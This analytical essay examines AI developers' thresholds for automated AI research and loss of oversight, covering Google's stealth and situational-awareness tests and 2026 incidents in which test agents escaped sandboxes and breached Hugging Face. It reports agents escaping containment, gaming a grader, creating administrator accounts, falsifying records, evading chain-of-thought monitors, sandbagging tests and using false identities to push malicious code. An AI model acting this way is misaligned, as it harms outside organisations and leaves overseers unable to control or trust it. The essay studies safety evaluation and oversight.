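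Eleven challenges measure situational awareness. The model works as an agent on a simulated computer, where a limit it hasn't been told about blocks its task. The limit might be a disabled tool or a cap on how much the model can write. To succeed, the model has to notice the limit and work out that it can change its own settings. This skill is different from recognising that it is being tested.

Each model attempts each challenge 50 times. It passes a situational awareness challenge if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts, and a stealth challenge if it outperforms the better half of the human participants. The safety case holds if the model passes fewer than nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges or fewer than four of the five stealth challenges. Phuong and colleagues call the exact numbers "somewhat arbitrary".

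They compared models with the top half of participants, not the top 5%, because the human samples had only 5 to 34 people. In a sample of five, the top half is two or three people. People scored unexpectedly low on the rule-breaking challenge, perhaps because they put less effort than the models into a long, complicated task. Low human scores make a model look stealthier than it is, which is the safer error. But a sample of five could just as easily include two people who are unusually good at deception, which would make the model look less stealthy than it is.

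No model came near the limits. The highest scores were three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and two of the five stealth challenges. The researchers also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but they tuned their prompts only for Gemini, so they had less confidence in the other results. Every model failed four of the situational awareness challenges in every attempt. The challenge most relevant to correction tests whether an agent can change how often a human must approve its actions. Only Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons at greater length, succeeded, and it did so in 15% of attempts.

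Gemini did surprisingly well at influencing people. Participants almost always chose the better job candidate when they worked alone or with an honest assistant. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to sabotage the decision, they chose the worse candidate without becoming suspicious in 43% of sessions, compared with 32% when human researchers played the same role, though the difference was not statistically significant. Much of Gemini's advantage seems to come from speed, since delaying its replies reduced its success by eight percentage points. An overseer who relies more on a quick assistant is easier to mislead, even if the deception isn't sophisticated.

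On the challenge about concealing interference, Deep Think scored 65 out of 100, and the better human participants averaged 76. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 18. The paper describes the models as "quite far" from the human level on this challenge, but Deep Think was only 11 points below it. The 47-point difference between two versions of the same generation is a reason to expect that a later model could pass several challenges at once.

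### How Google scores research skill

Google tests Gemini on AI research with RE-Bench, a benchmark that METR published in 2024. Each of its seven tasks takes a human engineer several hours. Google leaves out two that need internet access. In one of the remaining five, the model tries to make a training program run faster. In another, it uses experiments on small models to predict how best to build a larger one.

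According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model gets 32 hours, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and Google normally counts only the best one. To estimate the uncertainty, Google runs 24 attempts and repeatedly draws samples of 16 from them. It measures each result against a human-written solution and compares the score with those of the people in METR's original study.

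Counting the best attempt favours an erratic model. If one attempt in ten produces excellent work, the chance of at least one excellent result in 16 attempts is about 81%. Counting only the best is fair when the model can see its score, because a human engineer would also keep the best version. In the prediction task the score is hidden, so the model can't choose its best answer, and Google averages the attempts instead. Conceptual alignment research also lacks a visible score, so a high total on RE-Bench would be weak evidence that AI could do it.

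Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the two tasks described above and about the same on the other three. Its total remained "substantially below the alert threshold" for the research levels.

Google concluded that the model could not fully automate research, and inferred from this that it could not yet substantially accelerate research either. It reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a small part of a researcher's job, so a model that does poorly even on RE-Bench is unlikely to speed up the whole job. That is plausible for a model with low scores on every task, but a model may speed up research well before it can automate it. METR raised the same objection to Anthropic's argument.

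Google can also judge by its own research progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives two main findings from such an assessment: there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Neither finding includes a rate to compare with METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, and a good deal of acceleration could still fall short of "significant". Google has given figures for particular jobs. According to Engadget, Argon helped free up 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres, but that doesn't show how much faster Google now develops its models.

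### The verdicts from Gemini 2.5 to Argon

The table combines the results from Phuong and colleagues with Google's verdicts in its safety reports. The passage on Argon's capability levels comes from the report's summary, which thezvi quotes.

| Model | Stealth | Situational awareness | AI research | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Passed 2 of 5 | Passed 2 of 11 | Below alert threshold | Cyber alert threshold reached |
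| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Passed 1 of 4 | Passed 3 of 11 | Below alert threshold | Cyber and weapons alert thresholds reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Passed 1 of 4 | Passed 3 of 11 | Below alert threshold | Cyber alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Could not rule out approaching the stealth level | Covered by the same verdict | No significant end-to-end acceleration | Could not rule out approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biology |

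Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came between the last two models in the table, also reached the cyber alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

The rows don't all use the same scale. For weapons, Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached a critical level, then decided after further analysis that it had not. By the time it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it had recalibrated its framework to put more weight on real-world harm. The newer model fell below the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on some of the biology questions.

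Google also changed the stealth scale, testing Gemini 3 Pro on four challenges instead of five. It probably left out the hiring test, at which Gemini had matched or beaten humans. That test needs human participants, and Deep Think had not taken it either. With five challenges, a model that passes four reaches the researchers' 80% limit. With four, three passes make only 75%, so the limit is harder to reach because a model has to pass every challenge. Google did not commit to applying the limit mechanically.

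A small set of tests can quickly become too easy, as happened in cybersecurity. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of Google's 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google could still conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level because the model solved none of the 13 harder challenges Google had ready, which simulated complete attacks. There was no comparable set of harder challenges for stealth when Phuong and colleagues wrote, and they called for harder and more realistic ones.

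Google's disclosure has improved since Fortune (2025) reported that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics saw as breaking its promises to governments. The Argon report is 217 pages long. thezvi welcomes this but complains that Google changes which older model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He also notes that all three companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then form an overall judgement, which he thinks works only in a company with a strong safety culture.

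The Argon verdict is hard to interpret because it contains two layers of doubt. The stealth level is defined by what Google cannot rule out, and Google said it could not rule out that Argon was *approaching* that level. Google had a clearer rule for Gemini 3 Pro. If it could not rule out that a model was at a critical level, it would say so and add safeguards accordingly. The wording may have made little practical difference for Argon, since Google did assess the risk of losing control and built a platform for monitoring agents. It will matter more when Google and an outside critic disagree about whether a model needs those measures.

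### When a model fails the tests

A failed test supports the safety case only if the model could not have done better, for example with a different prompt. Phuong and colleagues found that agents often failed the situational awareness challenges because they never noticed the hidden limit or never tried changing their settings. When the researchers told them about the settings, they succeeded far more often. The researchers count this as confirmation that the models lacked awareness, and it does show that about the models as tested. But an agent inside a company may work among manuals and code comments that contain the same hint, and with that hint a model that failed the challenges could pass them.

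Scores also depend on which version of a model the testers choose. None of the three Gemini 2.5 models tested passed more than two stealth challenges, but together they passed three different ones, one short of the limit. A developer judging what its technology could do with better prompting might reasonably use the combined count.

The pass mark for situational awareness is 20%, so a model can also fail these challenges while having some of the ability they test. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one with a success rate of 18% (95% confidence interval 9% to 31%). A 20% cut-off may be sensible for a test with 50 attempts, but a company with thousands of agents needs to know about much rarer successes.

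Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, and Phuong and colleagues took no measures against it. Their argument has some built-in protection, because a model needs a fair amount of situational awareness to realise that a low score would serve its goals. This protection fails if the model already has that awareness, so the tests are least reliable for the models they are meant to catch.

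Comparing successive models helps a little. If a generally more capable model does worse than its predecessor, testers should ask why. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro in many cases, and much lower on one of the email challenges. A model that was holding back could produce these scores, but so could prompts that suited the older model better or a change in how the newer one approaches problems. Deep Think also scored zero on that email challenge, and nobody suspected sabotage. Training the model to do well on the challenges and then testing it again would help to separate these explanations.

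Google has since paid more attention to the problem. Its assessment of Argon's weapons knowledge includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence conflicts on how much this affects the results.

### When a model passes

Failing these challenges is stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing them is that it is dangerous. Phuong and colleagues deliberately made the challenges fairly easy, so a model that fails them would very probably fail at the same task in a real setting. A model that passes might still be unable to deceive a competent security team. Passing also doesn't show that a model is inclined to try, because the testers instructed it to pursue the secret task.

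A model's inclinations have so far mattered little to Google's verdicts, because Google argues that its models are unable to cause severe harm whatever their inclinations. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts agreed that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. This was a reasonable conclusion in November 2025. In terms of the earlier calculation, p may not have been small, so safety depended on a low q. If a later model had the same propensity but passed the stealth tests, Google would have to withdraw the reassurance.

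The same outside testing included attempts to sabotage AI research. Gemini 3 Pro was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complicated sabotage with many steps. These sabotage tests are more relevant to the danger of using AI for alignment research than RE-Bench or the stealth challenges, because they measure whether a model could corrupt the work that people rely on. At the time, Google regarded its research thresholds as a more mature way to manage misalignment risk than the stealth tests, which it called exploratory. RE-Bench is better established than the stealth tests, but a model could get a perfect score on it without being able to deceive anyone.

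Once a model passes, a developer using Phuong and colleagues' framework can still make a safety case by arguing that its safeguards would stop a scheming model, or that the model is trustworthy and would not scheme. Both arguments need evidence that the sixteen challenges don't supply. The monitors in the challenges can't see the model's reasoning, so the results don't show whether a monitor that could see it would have caught the deception. The results also don't show how quickly staff would respond, or whether they could stop every copy of the model.

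Evidence of trustworthiness gets harder to interpret at the same point. In a passage of reasoning that thezvi quotes, Argon rejects a deceptive action on the grounds that it would become a famous example in a research paper. Argon behaved well, but the reason it wrote down might not apply if it expected no one to write the paper. One passage doesn't establish how the model usually reasons.

The evidence about safeguards is somewhat better. Google rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about its output. It also says it avoids training models directly against its monitors, a practice that could teach them to hide their reasoning. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks.

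That penalty keeps the monitoring useful, as with GPT-6 Astra, but it could shrink in later models. Google could track this by running the stealth challenges with its actual monitors switched on, including those that read the chain of thought, and publishing how often the model still succeeds. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the monitors or trained a new model.

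## The 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their authority

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the two models behind the attack was below OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, and the other probably was too. The breach is therefore the best available test of whether people can lose control of AI systems before any model crosses a research threshold.

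### What the agents were supposed to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access, to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

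The agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared service that supplied them with software, and could reach the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

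The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to cheat the automated grader. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they went to Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

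Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and left. One had the same doubt and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with. A system that is willing to take instructions is easier to correct only if it can tell its overseers from everyone else.

### How the breach went on for so long

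OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an early version of the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

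On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Staff took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the service, erasing the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and built a new board.

They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access two days later, according to its own timeline, which Dubach summarises on a personal blog. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

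OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the escape. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained full control of a research cluster. On 20 July, staff connected this to the breach at Hugging Face, which had begun nine days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

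OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alert. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family and locked away the weights. It then found another copy still in use and shut that down on 29 July. It also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On the day of the alert, agents running a different internal model had found signing keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would therefore not have made the systems safe, because other agents could use what the original ones had left behind.

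### How OpenAI had rated the models

One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model at the High level for self-improvement, so Sol must have been below that level.

An internal research model did most of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first description of it as "even more capable" than Sol, and OpenAI later called it comparable to Sol in scale. OpenAI does not appear to have published a self-improvement rating for this model. It was probably below High, because the later GPT-6 Astra was not rated High. But the internal model could have been an exception, because OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, which are both useful in research.

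The evidence that control failed below the threshold comes from Sol as well as the internal model. Sol agents entered a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. However, they had help, since at least one used credentials from the message board and another repeated an attack that the internal model had already carried out. These actions show that a model below High can exceed its authority, but not that Sol would have escaped and attacked another company without the internal model.

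The cybersecurity levels gave more warning. OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model at that level before large-scale internal use. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that outside experts thought the models had reached Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, noted that the definition of Critical is open to dispute because it requires exploits "of all severity levels".

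Johnson also asked where the required misalignment safeguards were. When critics raised the same question about an earlier model in February, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said that model had not shown this ability. The agents in July worked for days, so OpenAI would struggle to use this defence again. The relevant threshold had been crossed, and the weak point was the company's response.

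### The breaches at Anthropic and Google

In late July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of these disclosures. Gemini models also escaped a test environment and hacked three companies, according to the Wall Street Journal report mentioned earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

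When these breaches became public, neither Anthropic nor Google had declared that a research threshold had been crossed. A misconfigured test is weaker evidence of lost control than the OpenAI case, because the model may get out through a gap that staff left open by mistake instead of defeating a barrier. But a company that does not know its test is connected to real systems is less able to notice what the model does there.

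### What prompted each pause

Most of the year's pauses followed an incident or a cybersecurity finding. The table lists OpenAI's main pauses and delays, and Anthropic's from November.

| Pause or delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident (Hugging Face) |
| OpenAI, 7 August: work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Cyber threshold (possible Critical rating) |
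| OpenAI, announced 18 August: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Incident and cyber threshold |
| OpenAI, until 28 August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and cyber threshold, with more evidence of alignment needed to proceed |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident (a model in training reached the internet) |
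| OpenAI, late September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November: initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security work |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The separate internal model that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. So the Astra pause of 7 August was a response to test results and expert assessments, not to anything Astra had done.

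No company said that a research threshold had prompted a pause. OpenAI came closest in August, when it wrote that "rapid progress in our internal research" had added urgency to its work on safeguards. Anthropic announced its delay 20 days after declaring its research threshold met, so the declaration may have contributed, but Anthropic gave security as the purpose.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on a model's tendencies before release. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If OpenAI had looked only at capability levels, it could have released the model with the usual safeguards. The reporting problem may remain in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released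 instead. That model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, though it could still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Faster alarms and a slow stop

OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. It has since extended the monitoring to evaluations. In October, OpenAI replayed the July activity with the extended monitoring in place. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

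The replay is encouraging, but it tested the monitors on a known case. During its investigation, OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so they should do well on the same events. The agents in the recording also wrote openly about what they were doing. A new kind of misbehaviour by a model that writes less down would be a harder test, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests.

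An alert also has no effect unless someone acts on it. On 27 June, responders received one, correctly traced its source and let the run continue. The replay can't show whether staff would have acted differently in July.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that the run "did not stop automatically as expected" and that this led to confusion about whether staff should stop it.

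OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced a month earlier, would have required a much earlier pause for an unresolved alert of the highest severity. Either this alert was not rated that severe, or the rule failed in its first public test. Detection had improved from days to minutes, so deciding to stop and carrying out that decision were now the slowest part of the response.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job needs an identification number, which the software running the model checks before it produces any output. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. This doesn't depend on the researcher's code, and if Control Room fails, it denies all requests. Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, whatever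 the model's research rating.

The attack on Hugging Face can be used to estimate the benefit of a faster stop. A reconstruction of the attack covers 17,613 actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July, or about 147 an hour if spread evenly over the five days. At that rate, agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds, about 70 in half an hour and nearly 370 in two and a half hours. The real pace was uneven, so the numbers could be much higher at busy times.

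The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. The research program can also keep running after it loses access to the model. In July, agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly checked for new commands. Cutting off the model would leave such a program without its operator but would not remove it.

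OpenAI also made escape harder by cutting its models off from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This should make escapes rarer, but staff would then have fewer chances to find out whether they can stop one quickly. Regular drills could make up for that.

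### Whether correction failed

On one reading, these incidents show that correctability failed well below the research thresholds. People have to notice misbehaviour before they can correct it, and OpenAI did not respond fully until nearly eight weeks after the first observation in late May. Its one partial correction, in early July, held for about a day after testing resumed. Hugging Face cut the agents off without knowing whose they were, before OpenAI knew of the problem there.

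The agents' attempts to alter their own records also support this reading. The attempts were meant to hide cheating from the grader, but an overseer depends on the same kind of record. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The two findings may concern different versions of the records. Either way, the volume of material was already a problem for human oversight. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents for much of their analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

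On the opposite reading, the agents could still be corrected even though containment failed. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the runs and locked the model away, and OpenAI's account of the shutdown describes no resistance from the agents. Safeguards that might have prevented the breach also existed, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests. When it later gave a model the instructions and tools used in its products, the model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold.

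OpenAI retired the internal model instead of retraining it, so the evidence that training can correct this behaviour comes from other models. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, in a test based on ExploitGym that offers models a planted opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also trained another model to remember its instructions better and found that it then followed them through longer sessions. When OpenAI replayed situations in which that model had misbehaved, new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor.

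In 10,000 runs, GPT-6 Cyber would go out of bounds about 7 times, compared with about 551 for the older model. Even seven could be too many when agents share what they find, since a single agent started the main message board in July. Models may also learn to recognise a test that resembles a famous incident. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to examine whether developers' planned fixes would reliably address the root causes of such misbehaviour.

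The second reading is right that OpenAI could still stop its models once it decided to, but it is too favourable about the earlier stages of the response. Correction, unlike containment, begins when people notice that a system has misbehaved, and OpenAI was slow to notice and slow to act even when it had the evidence. The main causes of the delay were gaps in monitoring, a mistaken decision on 27 June and poor communication between teams, any of which could occur with a model of almost any research ability. The models' ability to hide contributed little, because the agents discussed their plans in writing on OpenAI's own systems.

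OpenAI has fixed some of its organisational failures, which are easier to fix than a model that evades every monitor. But it could reconstruct the July breach in detail partly because the agents had written so much down. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

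## What the thresholds register and what they miss

The three companies now have eight thresholds that concern automated AI research or a model's ability to escape oversight. Six measure how much of the research AI could do or how much faster AI makes it. Only Google's stealth level and Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings are defined partly by a company's oversight or the access it gives its models.

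| Threshold | What it measures | Forward or back | Who judges | Where propensity and oversight come in | What crossing it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacing the research staff | Substitution | Forward: the ability counts before anyone uses it | Anthropic | Later, in an argument that Anthropic recommends but does not promise | Promises to delay that depend on rivals; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports |
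| Anthropic: doubled pace | Acceleration | Both: "observe or expect" | Anthropic | Later, in the same argument | The same, but the review rule may not cover existing models |
| Anthropic: high-stakes settings | Reliance and access, with some autonomy and subterfuge | Present conditions | Anthropic | Reliance and access in the definition; propensity later | A recommended argument against sabotage |
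| OpenAI: High | Acceleration of each researcher's work | Present help, against a 2024 baseline | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Neither in the definition; possibly a later report on misalignment safeguards | Security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical | Substitution or fivefold acceleration | One indicator each way | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Later, in the safeguards OpenAI must specify | A halt to further development until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
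| Google: stealth | Stealth and situational awareness | Forward: "cannot rule out" | Google | Basic oversight in the definition; propensity and extra safeguards later | Periodic risk assessments |
| Google: acceleration | Acceleration | Back | Google | Later, in the safety case | A safety case and stronger recommended security |
| Google: automation | Substitution of any capabilities team | Forward | Google | Later, in the safety case | A safety case and the strictest recommended security |

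Each company judges its own models, and no outsider can declare that a threshold has been crossed. Boards have some influence. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, notes that OpenAI's advisory group reports to a board committee as well as to the company's leaders, and that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How the eight do on the four tests

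OpenAI's High level is probably the lowest of the six research thresholds, but it still came too late to give warning of the July breach or of the decline in monitorability that began with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's doubled-pace threshold is fairly well placed because the company can act on a forecast, as it did in November. The levels at which AI can replace a whole research staff or any capabilities team come much later, when few people may still be able to check the work. OpenAI sets its Critical level roughly where it thinks oversight may fail, and Google's acceleration level applies only after AI has sped up research. Google's stealth level has the best chance of coming in time because it marks the point where a model may first get past basic checks.

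Anthropic's high-stakes threshold may come too early to show when the window closes. A company could be over the threshold for years while it relies heavily on agents with wide access. Anthropic partly makes up for this by recommending an argument that must meet a higher standard as models improve. The stealth level could also come too early if "basic oversight" means only the simplest checks.

Models could game some of these thresholds more easily than others. A model could deliberately fail Google's stealth challenges or OpenAI's research tests, although the words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on Google at the stealth level. A model could also deliberately fail tests of substitution, and nobody can fully test substitution without letting models do the whole job. A company's overall pace is harder to fake because it comes from many models and experiments, but the measurement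 is imprecise, as METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic shows. Staff can judge access from permission records instead of testing the model. Those records can also mislead, since OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created during the summer's incidents.

Crossing OpenAI's Critical level would probably change the most, because OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards. However, it may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without similar protection. OpenAI's High level mainly brings security controls, which do little to help staff notice a misbehaving agent. Google requires a safety case at both research levels but only periodic risk assessments for stealth, so the level most relevant to correction has the weakest consequences. Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its rivals, and it does not guarantee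 its argument against sabotage.

### The case for relying on capability

A limit on what a model can do holds whatever its motives. If a developer has strong evidence that at most one in 1,000 of a model's attempts to escape correction would succeed, it can expect at most one escape per 1,000 episodes, even if the model tries in every one. A developer could claim the same figure for a model that would always succeed but tries in only one episode in 1,000, but that claim would rest on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

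In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki predicts that the main forms of alignment auditing will degrade further as models improve, and that models will become more aware of both evaluation and training. Alignment tests still have some value, since they led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model skilled at hiding its tendencies and inclined to do so would probably have passed. Passing these tests is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model is aligned, though failing them remains informative.

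Research thresholds also capture a strain on oversight that doesn't depend on bad behaviour. Suppose agents complete 2,000 tasks a week, 1% of the tasks contain a serious honest mistake, and people can check 1,000 tasks thoroughly. People will miss about 10 mistakes a week. If the agents' output grows fivefold and people still check 1,000 tasks, they will miss about 90, even though the models are no less honest or careful than before.

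OpenAI warned in September that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand", as quoted in Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*. In November it added that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI wants limits on how far AI intelligence exceeds people's, and says these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Setting them would require measuring more than propensity.

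A model that does research also becomes a more valuable target for attackers. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) points out that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build, regardless of the agent's own tendencies.

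Capability thresholds also give governments a reason to look closely at some companies and leave the rest alone. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on capability, which would apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. A government would waste effort by inspecting every small developer's monitoring systems, so a capability threshold is useful for choosing whom to inspect even if it doesn't measure how good a company's oversight is.

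### The case against

Oversight can change a lot while a model's capability stays the same. In OpenAI's replay of the July breach, better monitoring raised an alert roughly 500 times sooner than in the original incident, although the recorded agents were just as capable. Oversight could just as easily get worse if a company cut the time its staff spend on reviews or lost the engineers who understand its training code, and its models' test scores wouldn't show the decline.

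More capable models can improve oversight. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a new generation of models improves monitors more than it improves agents' ability to evade them, attempts to escape correction become less likely to succeed. A research threshold would be crossed at the same point whether monitoring or evasion improved more.

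Research skill and skill at subversion can also develop separately. When the UK AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge in July, they took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary products. But none of OpenAI's five research tests would measure an agent's skill at impersonating people.

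Training can change a model's tendencies without a new base model, the model produced by the first large stage of training. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that OpenAI hopes to put the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra through further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. If OpenAI succeeds, a model it withheld for deception and a model it considers fit to release will share a base model and perhaps have similar research skill.

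A company can confirm acceleration only after it has happened. Forecasts can provide earlier warning, but even well-informed people have forecast badly. thezvi's post on METR's investigation reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July breach, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times. A company that trusted Greenblatt's forecast would not have declared a doubling in advance.

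Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a threshold doesn't need to measure correctability if crossing it prompts a company to examine its oversight. This is a good answer if oversight still works when the threshold is crossed and the company acts on what it finds. But the threshold doesn't prompt a company to examine its oversight of models below it, and a company that first examines its oversight after the crossing has no earlier results for comparison.

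### Shared measures with an oversight trigger

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed international standards for automated AI research. One of its stated goals is to find ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". The standards would include common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to the Greek technology outlet Infocom. They would also cover how companies classify, track and report incidents.

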